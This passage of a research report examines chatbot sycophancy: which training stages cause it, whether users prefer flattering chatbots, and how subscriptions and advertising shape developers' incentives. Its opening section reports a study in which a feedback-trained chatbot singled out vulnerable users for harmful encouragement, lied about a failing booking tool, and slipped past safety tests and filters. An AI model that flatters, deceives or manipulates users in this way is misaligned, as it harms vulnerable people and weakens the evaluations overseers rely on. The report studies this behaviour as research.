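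The researchers also tested a population in which just 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, though only in the therapy-style conversations. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The background information often described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the result held when the researchers removed that clue.

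Standard sycophancy and toxicity tests often showed no change after training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they showed none at all. An A/B test of average satisfaction would miss the harm too. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but with the failing booking tool, the chatbot switched from lying to the subtler behavior of talking users out of the trip.

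Williams and colleagues see an important difference between users and paid annotators. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A deployed chatbot can use what the user has told it, possibly including what they said last month. The study's obvious weakness is that no real person gave feedback. The researchers decided what the vulnerable users would reward, so the experiment shows what training on such users' feedback does, but not how many of them exist. Still, if it is enough for 2% of users to be vulnerable, a developer can't dismiss the risk by showing that most users are sensible.

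### Where sycophancy appears during training

Earlier work suggests that human preferences are to blame, but Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) complain in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that researchers have often repeated this explanation without testing the earlier stages of training. They used three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage: the base model that only predicts text, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model after preference training on preferred and rejected answers, and the final release. They ran the same three tests on each copy, so a change in results from one copy to the next suggests that the training between them caused it.

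The table gives the percentage of answers that counted as sycophantic. "Caving" means abandoning a correct answer after the user disputes it, "opinion" means siding with the user's stated view, and "social" covers behaviour such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caving | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
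| Caving | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Caving | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Across all nine, the average change is about 0.3 points. By contrast, social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of fine-tuning. The biggest late increase, nearly 12 points in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, came after the preference stage, when its developers used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.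 It is not obvious why such training should make a model agree with people's politics.

Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. On average, fine-tuning and preference examples produced it to a broadly similar degree, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. But preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones in all three model families, so the preference data also favored sycophancy, as expected.

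Percentage points can understate that push when a score is already high, as the formula above implies. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on opinions roughly doubles the odds of agreement. A more serious problem is that much of the fine-tuning data came from frontier models that had already gone through preference training. If human ratings had made those models more flattering, fine-tuning on their text could have passed on the flattery. The experiment would then count an indirect effect of ratings as an effect of fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

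A related study helps explain why researchers disagree about the stage. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 copies of open models using multiple-choice questions. They separated the influence of a user's suggestion from how firmly the model held its own answer. Firmness is the gap

log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

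before the suggestion, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that gap. The model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A model that gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20% has a gap of 1.1, so a push of 2 changes its answer. With probabilities of 97% and 1%, the gap is 4.6 and the same push changes nothing visible. Post-training made models firmer, so it could make them look more independent even when a suggestion influenced them just as much.

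On this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim carried more weight than one from a stranger known to be unreliable. But after a bare objection such as "Are you sure?", the base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained copy caved more often than its base at the same level of firmness. The increase began at fine-tuning. The preference stage then reduced caving in Tülu 3 and increased it in an earlier version of OLMo, the same directions Yang and colleagues found for those two families.

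The studies disagree about how often base models cave, with Yang and colleagues reporting high rates. Their simulated users escalated from simple objections to arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used an objection that gave no reason. Base models may cave to an argument but not to mere displeasure. Both studies find that fine-tuning leaves a model sycophantic before preference training starts. The effect of preference training then depends on the recipe, and neither study tested a large commercial model trained on millions of daily choices.

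### Votes, automated judges and user profiles

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for pressure to agree at several stages, including human preference data, training with automated judges, and the personal information that a finished chatbot receives. They also tried to separate justified from unjustified agreement. The distinction matters because a chatbot should agree with a user who is right.

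For the human data, they compared preferred answers with rejected ones in three collections. The preferred answer was more often the more validating one than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LM Arena), and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. In many comparisons the two answers were equally validating.

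Much of the preference for validation occurred where the user was right. In the Anthropic data, the margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. This makes the 2023 finding look less damning, but users being right can't easily explain all of it, because Sharma and colleagues included truthfulness as a separate feature. The Chatbot Arena votes are more worrying because the margin for invalid moral and interpersonal claims was 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. Of the three groups, Arena voters are the most like people rating responses in ChatGPT. The overall bias toward validation can therefore be weak even when it is strong in the conversations where validation does harm.

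Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models using automated judges, not these votes, so the margins don't show what training on the votes would do. They picked 20 attractive-sounding values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, small models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them and 37.9% for models trained with neutral instructions. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. Replacing users with an automated judge can therefore bring back some of the pressure toward sycophancy, depending on what the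 developer asks the judge to reward.

The largest effect came from adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message, without further training. Across 14 models, this increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the person. The profiles and messages were synthetic and designed to invite sycophancy, so the size of the effect in everyday use could be quite different. The 7 points should not be ranked against the 23-point margin in Arena votes, because one is a change in a model's behaviour and the other is a difference between answers that people chose and rejected.

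### What would remain without production ratings

If a developer stopped using thumbs ratings and side-by-side votes from its product, most of its chatbot's general tendency to agree with users would probably remain. In the open models that Yang and colleagues tested, the version from before preference training scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as the version from after it, on every test. Fine-tuning data would still contain agreeable answers, automated judges could still reward them, and the chatbot could still use its memory of a user to infer what that user would like to hear.

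That figure doesn't estimate how much of ChatGPT's flattery would survive. The open models went through a preference stage chosen by their developers, and a company that puts more weight on its users' approval could get a much larger increase, as OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update implies. Dropping ratings would most plausibly reduce what training on approval adds, including excessive cheerfulness and habits learned for particular kinds of user. It might also remove some useful information about bad answers, which Chai's ratings identified comparatively well.

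Meta already has the chatbots it needs to measure how much the weight on hearts added to sycophancy, at least for one product and one kind of click. The three chatbots served real users and differed only in that weight. Meta could run them through a sycophancy test that distinguishes justified from unjustified agreement. Han and colleagues reported tone, helpfulness, safety and the number of goodbyes.

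## Whether users prefer flattering models

Developers have a commercial reason to leave flattery in a chatbot if it leads users to rate the chatbot higher and come back more often. Recent experiments show that people like a chatbot that takes their side, but there is little evidence from them that people want more flattery than ordinary chatbots already provide. Few studies have tested whether flattery brings users back.

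### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each writer to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a rewritten version that sided with Reddit. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, one version of the chatbot was told to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite.

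After the live chats, people who had talked to the flattering version rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, where willingness fell by 21% in one experiment and 28% in the other. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

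Participants still preferred the flattering version. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more, and their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. A warm, chatty style didn't affect how much the advice changed people's view of the conflict, so making the chatbot sound more formal probably wouldn't solve the problem.

The comparison is weak because participants heard either that they were right or that they were wrong, with no neutral version. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left this out because people often took neutral answers as approval. In the live chats, the critical chatbot had to condemn the user whatever the story was. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants had presumably behaved reasonably and had good grounds for giving that chatbot a low rating. The experiments show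 that people prefer an adviser who takes their side to one who takes the other side, but not that they want more flattery than they already get.

Cheng and colleagues also write that sycophancy "drives engagement". Their evidence is what people said at the end of a paid survey about whether they would use the chatbot again, which is much weaker than observing whether they do.

### Financial and other decisions

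In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering version of it. They recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund, forecasting a company's earnings, and deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then, at random, they either decided immediately or first chatted for up to four minutes with one of the two chatbots. The flattering chatbot had the same instructions as the ordinary one, plus one sentence telling it to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

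The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic, because 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. With the extra sentence, the share rose to 77%.

After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been and chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. They knew that the researchers would act on one of these choices for one participant in a hundred, which gave them a small reason to answer honestly. Half the chats used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2.

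| Measure | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share wanting the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The losses from extra sycophancy are tiny, and the loss in reuse is only marginally significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 points to zero. This is weak evidence that people dislike extra flattery, but better evidence that it wouldn't have won the developer any customers, at least for this kind of task. Using a better model helped much more.

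Participants may have rated the more sycophantic chatbot lower because it was less informative. Compared with no chat, the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. The more sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect on this gap. Many of the tasks paid a bonus for a good answer, and a chatbot that mostly repeats users' own reasons doesn't help them much in earning it.

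Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether companies were making their models more flattering over time. They sent 60 opening messages from the experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the arguments in the replies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. From 2024 onwards, one-sidedness rose slightly, but the trend was not statistically distinguishable from no change. If it continued, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as that chatbot.

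This is evidence against a steady race to flatter users. However, the messages were all about the experiment's tasks, and the models ran under the experiment's instructions, without the memory of the user that a consumer app might have. A company's newer models could be as balanced as its older ones about savings decisions but more flattering about relationships, and this test would not detect the change.

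### Why the results differ

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from what each team compared. Cheng and colleagues checked that their flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so it resembles Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline more than their extra-sycophantic version. Cheng and colleagues compared a normal level of flattery with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal level with an unusually high one. Users could easily prefer the normal level in both cases.

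A later study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), included both comparisons. In it, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, the second put accuracy ahead of agreement, the third was mildly sycophantic and the fourth was strongly so. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust.

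When a simulated user repeatedly disputed its answers to factual questions, the strongly sycophantic version had a final accuracy of 9%, compared with 60% for the default and 82% for the accuracy-first version. This extra compliance did not measurably increase its approval among real users. But with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of about a quarter of a point. Naveed and Fain also can't say whether people disliked the accuracy-first version for disagreeing or for how it sounded when it disagreed.

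The subject of the conversation probably matters too. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, users favoured the more validating answer by 7.8 percentage points when they made a contested factual claim and by 19.6 points when the contested claim was moral or interpersonal. Anthropic's crowdworkers showed the same pattern more weakly, with margins of 9.8 and 14.7 points. Someone asking whether they treated their sister badly has more of their self-image at stake than someone choosing how much to save. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy might have stronger effects on more personal decisions.

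In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 55% chose the affirming version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

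Even this result doesn't show that users want more flattery than usual. GPT-4o tends to validate people without being told to, so the researchers made the neutral version by using a second step to remove the validating language from its answers. The neutral version was therefore less affirming than the ordinary product. Nearly half the participants also chose one of the other two versions, so the preference for affirmation was common but far from universal.

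Many people have now used the same chatbot for months, but no experiment discussed here lasted that long. Conlon and Schwardmann's chats lasted about three minutes each, and Cheng and colleagues studied a single conversation or reply. People might tire of praise after a month, or they might come to rely on it. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who used the affirming version of a chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, and the increase was steeper than for the neutral version. But their other ratings after each conversation, such as how good they felt, stayed flat or declined slightly.

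### The preferred level of flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to users' "bliss point", the economist's term for the amount beyond which more of something makes a person less satisfied. The experiments fit this idea reasonably well when ordered by how flattering their two versions were.

| Study | Less flattering version | More flattering version | Which users preferred |
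|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemns the user | About as affirming as commercial models | More flattering |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4o without validating language | GPT-4o with instructions to affirm | More flattering |
| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Default model | More flattering |
| Naveed and Fain | Default model | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No clear difference |
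| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to commercial models | More one-sided than any of them | Less flattering, by a little |

Users' approval seems to rise with flattery up to roughly the level of today's default models, then level off or fall slightly. But the table mixes different models and topics, and nobody has measured approval across the full range of flattery in one group of users. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a chatbot less sycophantic than their baseline, so their participants might have preferred one.

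The preferred level of flattery also differs between people. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied discussions in Reddit's ChatGPT community from the second half of 2025. Some users were exasperated that every answer began by praising their question. Others, particularly people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, looked for affirmation and found it helpful. The protest over GPT-5's cooler tone in August 2025 also suggests that some people wanted more flattery than OpenAI was then offering. A chatbot that adapted to each user could give more flattery to those who want it without annoying the others.

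If users like flattery only up to a certain level, the commercial argument for it is limited, because a company that cares only about approval has no reason to exceed that level. The level can still be higher than is good for users, because they give their approval before most of the consequences arrive.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that a chatbot's level of flattery is s and that users' immediate approval is 10s − s², which is highest at s = 5. Suppose also that each unit of flattery does 6 units of harm that users notice only later, or never connect with the chatbot. Their overall welfare is then

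10s − s² − 6s = 4s − s²

which is highest at s = 2.

| Level of flattery | Immediate approval | Overall welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | −5 |
| 6 | 24 | −12 |

A company that maximises approval stops at 5. It can truthfully say that its users don't want a more flattering chatbot, although they would be better off with a much less flattering one or even, in this example, with no chatbot at all.

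In the example, approval changes little near its peak, so reducing flattery from 5 to 4 lowers approval by only 4% while raising welfare by 5 units. If real companies are close to the peak, they could probably make a modest cut without upsetting many people. Reducing flattery to 2 would lower approval by 36%, and a company might well refuse to do that voluntarily.

### Immediate approval and later welfare

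How far the example applies to real chatbots depends on whether flattery does delayed harm. The best evidence comes from the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about possibly unwise things they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

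People who used the affirmingchatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than those who used the neutral one. But they became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers think the chatbot made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot. In the affirming group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

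The effect was small, and the researchers had planned to treat this outcome as exploratory. People in the affirming group didn't spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different. Still, a developer who asked for a rating after each conversation would have concluded that the affirming version was better, and would have found the downside only by asking people about their friends.

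Flattering chatbots may also harm people who never rate them. When a user decides not to apologise after an argument, the other person loses something too, and the user's ratings don't capture that loss. Cheng and colleagues found that users became less willing to make amends, which could be a harm of this kind, although they measured intentions and didn't track what happened to the relationships.

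Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more reassuring. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further towards whatever they were already inclined to do. The baseline chatbot instead pushed people away from their initial inclinations, and it improved accuracy despite being sycophantic. People can therefore be better off with a somewhat flattering chatbot than with none, and might do better still with a less flattering one. However, the extra flattery may have misled people about their own decisions. In tasks with a correct solution, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors less than the baseline did, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Yet it gave participants a larger increase in certainty that they had chosen well, even though they rated it slightly less useful.

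Flattery may hardly matter in some everyday tasks. Naveed and Fain asked another 198 people to draft two emails, get feedback from one of the four versions and revise the emails. The final emails were about equally good whichever version gave the feedback. However, the tasks were easy, and an automated grader scored the emails.

### Whether users notice, and whom they blame

Flattering users would bring a developer little benefit if they recognised the flattery and discounted it. People do notice strong flattery. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of a highly sycophantic chatbot would give a higher sycophancy rating than a random user of a restrained one about 95% of the time. The two kinds were somewhat harder to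 tell apart by their uncritical agreement when the conversation was personal than when it was about a moral question.

Milder flattery is easier to miss. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a news article about research by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective. One reason may be that the models seldom say outright that the user is right. When a user asked whether it was wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model replied that this was "unconventional" but seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The equal ratings don't quite prove that people can't detect bias, because the critical chatbot was just as biased in the other direction.

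Knowing about flattery may not protect people from it. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the study, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. In one of the study's experiments, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI responded to the chatbot's advice much as other participants did.

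Noshin and colleagues found Reddit users testing ChatGPT for flattery. Some proposed deliberately bad business ideas to see if it would object. Others gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or pretended their own work was someone else's. The researchers had searched for posts using words related to sycophancy, so these users were much more likely than the average user to have noticed it.

There is little evidence about whom users blame for flattery. Some of the Reddit users thought that the "Would you like me to..." at the end of ChatGPT's replies was there to maximise engagement, which attributes it to the company's design choices. One complained that the system seemed optimised to agree with its users. The study doesn't show how common such views are, or whether people who hold them stop using the product. A company's reputation is at less risk if most users think the flattery is a quirk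 of the technology than if they think it is deliberate.

### Whether flattery brings users back

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public field data linking a chatbot's measured sycophancy to how many of its users return. Field research on sycophancy of any kind is only beginning. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a report on a randomised trial of a chatbot for personal reflection, measures the deployed chatbot's sycophancy and whether that sycophancy harmed the outcomes the trial was meant to improve. The researchers knew of no earlier field study that had done this, but they were not studying retention.

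*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses real conversations, some from people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot within months. Conversations continued more than twice as long on average after a message in which either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot ascribed grand significance to something, which is close to flattery, also predicted longer conversations. But people already absorbed in a conversation may prompt the chatbot to write such messages, so the correlation doesn't show which came first. Conversation length is also a poor measure of retention, as Chai's results showed.

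The controlled experiments can't fill this gap because their participants were paid, and a paid participant's behavior is weak evidence of whether an unpaid user would come back. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their four versions in how many messages people exchanged, but they paid participants to do a set task. In the three-week experiment, dropout was similar across the three chatbots, at about 16% overall, but participants received a bonus for finishing all twelve conversations.

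The closest thing to direct evidence is still the account of four unnamed OpenAI employees, who said users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to HH. If they are right, users in April 2025 preferred more flattery than the version HH replaced gave them, at least over a short test. OpenAI has not published the figures.

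## How returning users become revenue

If the four OpenAI employees are right that HH brought people back more often, that version of ChatGPT could have earned the company more money. But the developer pays for the computing needed to generate every answer, and it recovers that cost only if the visit helps keep a subscriber, lets it show an advertisement or leads to a later sale. Whether long conversations are profitable too depends on how the company charges.

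### How OpenAI came to count return visits

Nick Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help it develop products that would make money. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company, which counted ChatGPT's use by the hour, day, week and month. Some staff found the tracking controversial and questioned whether usage mattered at all, which is a different concern from whether the numbers would push the chatbot towards flattery. They evidently lost the argument, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later bought the measurement company.

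OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and explains it most fully in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want more from it and decide to subscribe. OpenAI presents this link between usefulness, return visits and revenue as a reason why its interests match its users'.

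Return visits are an imperfect measure of whether a chatbot helped someone, because people may return out of habit or loneliness. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, on average. Unhappy people may just use chatbots more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. But a developer that judges its product by return visits counts these people as successes. It could survey users about whether they finished what they came to do, but server logs record return visits automatically.

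### What a subscriber is worth

Suppose that a fixed share of subscribers cancels every month. If the share is 5%, the average subscriber stays for 1/0.05 = 20 months, and if it is 4%, for 25 months. Over that time the company earns

(monthly income − monthly cost of serving) / monthly share who cancel.

The figures below are invented. The subscription costs $20 a month, and heavier use makes the subscriber more expensive to serve.

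| Subscriber | Cancel each month | Cost per month | Advertising income per month | Value over the subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light use | 5% | $8 | none | $240 |
| Light use, fewer cancellations | 4% | $8 | none | $300 |
| Heavier use, fewer cancellations | 4% | $11 | none | $225 |
| Light use, with ads | 5% | $8 | $1 | $260 |
| Heavier use, with ads | 4% | $11 | $3 | $300 |

Cutting cancellations by one percentage point adds $60 per subscriber, or $60 million for every million people who sign up. A company therefore has good reason to notice if one candidate model retains subscribers better than another. But if the same change increases chatbot use enough to raise the monthly cost of serving each subscriber to $11, the company earns $15 less per subscriber than it did before. The change increases earnings only if that monthly cost stays below $10.40.

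On a flat subscription, the ideal customer opens the app every morning, asks one quick question and never cancels. A company that relies on subscriptions can sincerely say that it doesn't want to maximise time spent, because extra use adds expense but no revenue. It still has a strong interest in return visits, and therefore in flattery if flattery increases them. In Chai's experiment, the longest conversations came with the smallest gain in retention, which suggests that a developer can raise one without raising the other by much.

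Advertising changes the calculation because a heavy user sees more ads. In the last two rows, the heavy user is worth $40 more than the light one, despite still costing $3 a month more to serve. The example leaves out the cost of attracting subscribers and treats a dollar in two years as equal to a dollar now. These simplifications affect the totals but not the direction of the argument.

Free users who see no ads bring in no revenue until they subscribe. If such a user costs $1 a month to serve and has a 1% chance each month of becoming a $240 subscriber, the expected revenue is $2.40 a month, and the company should want the user to keep coming back. If the chance is below about 0.4%, the company loses money on each such user. This may be why chatbot companies limit free use, which they would have little reason to do if they only wanted to maximise time spent.

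### Four ways of charging

| Source of income | What increases it | What longer conversations do | Who decides whether to keep paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Fewer cancellations | Raise costs | The user |
| Advertising | More ads seen and acted on | Raise costs and income | The advertiser |
| Metered business contract | More paid use | Raise costs and income | The employer |
| Companion app | Attachment to the character | Raise costs, may deepen attachment | The user |

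Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that depends on business customers. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all of it came from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, and that Anthropic has never sold an advertisement. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. Anthropic has relatively few consumer users. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

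Metered contracts reward heavy use, since a customer who sends twice as many requests pays about twice as much. But the employer pays, not the user, and may never see the flattery. An employer who buys a coding assistant can check whether the code works and what it cost. In its filing, Anthropic advertises a 40% cut in customers' cost per task from one model to the next, which suggests that it wants more than heavier use. Customers also seem to buy less eagerly when the models disappoint them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% above the second quarter's, and links the slower growth to a period of poorer practical quality in its models. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonal, which could also explain the slowdown.

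Revenue from business customers weakens the incentive to flatter users but doesn't remove it. Employees choose which tool to open, and if a manager judges the purchase by how many of them use it, the developer's revenue still depends on users returning.

Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, according to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026). Its assistant works inside ad-funded apps, so a conversation without ads can still earn Meta money if it brings someone back to Instagram or Facebook. Meta is also the best-documented example of what an ad-funded company trains on. Its researchers explicitly linked both the hearts reward and the release tests for its chat characters to users coming back. The link between retention and advertising income is an inference from how Meta makes money, though a fairly safe one.

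Companion apps sell a relationship with a chatbot. Replika, which lets people create a chatbot friend, used OpenAI's models in 2020, and its use boomed during the pandemic. Replika's former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many people fell in love with their companions. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Attachment makes users willing to pay for such an app, and a price rise is most profitable among those who would find it hardest to leave.

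Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its models' answers on eating disorders and suicide and thought it risky to let Replika use the models. Other staff replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together. Krueger said that training chatbots to keep people coming back presented risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI's staff had discussed the problem about two years before the company hired anyone to count ChatGPT's visitors.

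### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

OpenAI's chief executive once called advertising a "last resort", as Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. On 16 January 2026, the company announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that it would test ads for adults in the United States who use the free version or Go, a plan that costs $8 a month. Plus, Pro and the business plans would have no ads. A labelled ad would appear below an answer when a product was relevant to the conversation. OpenAI said the income would help more people use ChatGPT with fewer usage limits.

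By the end of August, the annualised run rate of OpenAI's advertising business, which scales recent income up to a full year, had reached $1 billion, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company had tens of thousands of advertisers and more than a billion weekly users. In early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether the higher pace will last.

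Divided among a billion people, $3 billion a year is 25 cents per person per month. The average for people who see ads must be higher, since it excludes those on ad-free plans, but it is probably well below the $1 and $3 in the example. In that example, a heavy user has to bring in at least 60 cents a month before heavier use can increase profit, even if light users bring in nothing. The example also puts ads on a $20 plan for simplicity, while OpenAI shows them only to people who pay $8 or nothing. Advertising may therefore give OpenAI only a weak reason to want longer conversations at present. That reason will get stronger if ad income per user keeps growing or computing gets cheaper.

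### What OpenAI promised

Two of the five principles OpenAI published with its January announcement are relevant to training. In one, OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which it optimises for what is most helpful to the user. In the other, it states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and says it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

The promise about time doesn't cover return visits, which OpenAI had said five months earlier that it watches, or thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices. A company could keep that promise and still release whichever version brought the most people back each day. The promise about helpful answers also depends on how OpenAI judges helpfulness, which it does partly by users' approval.

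The design of the ads provides some protection. OpenAI said it would not place them near sensitive or regulated subjects such as health, mental health and politics, or show them to users it believes are under 18. It later told the Associated Press that it disallows advertising aimed at children, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. Someone talking to ChatGPT about their depression should therefore see no ads during that conversation. The experiments on flattery found that people wanted it most in personal matters, while the most valuable conversations for an advertiser are probably about things like which laptop to buy. The conversation about depression could still bring in ad revenue indirectly if the user came to rely on ChatGPT and asked it about laptops the following week. That revenue would depend on the return visit, which the promise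 about time spent doesn't cover.

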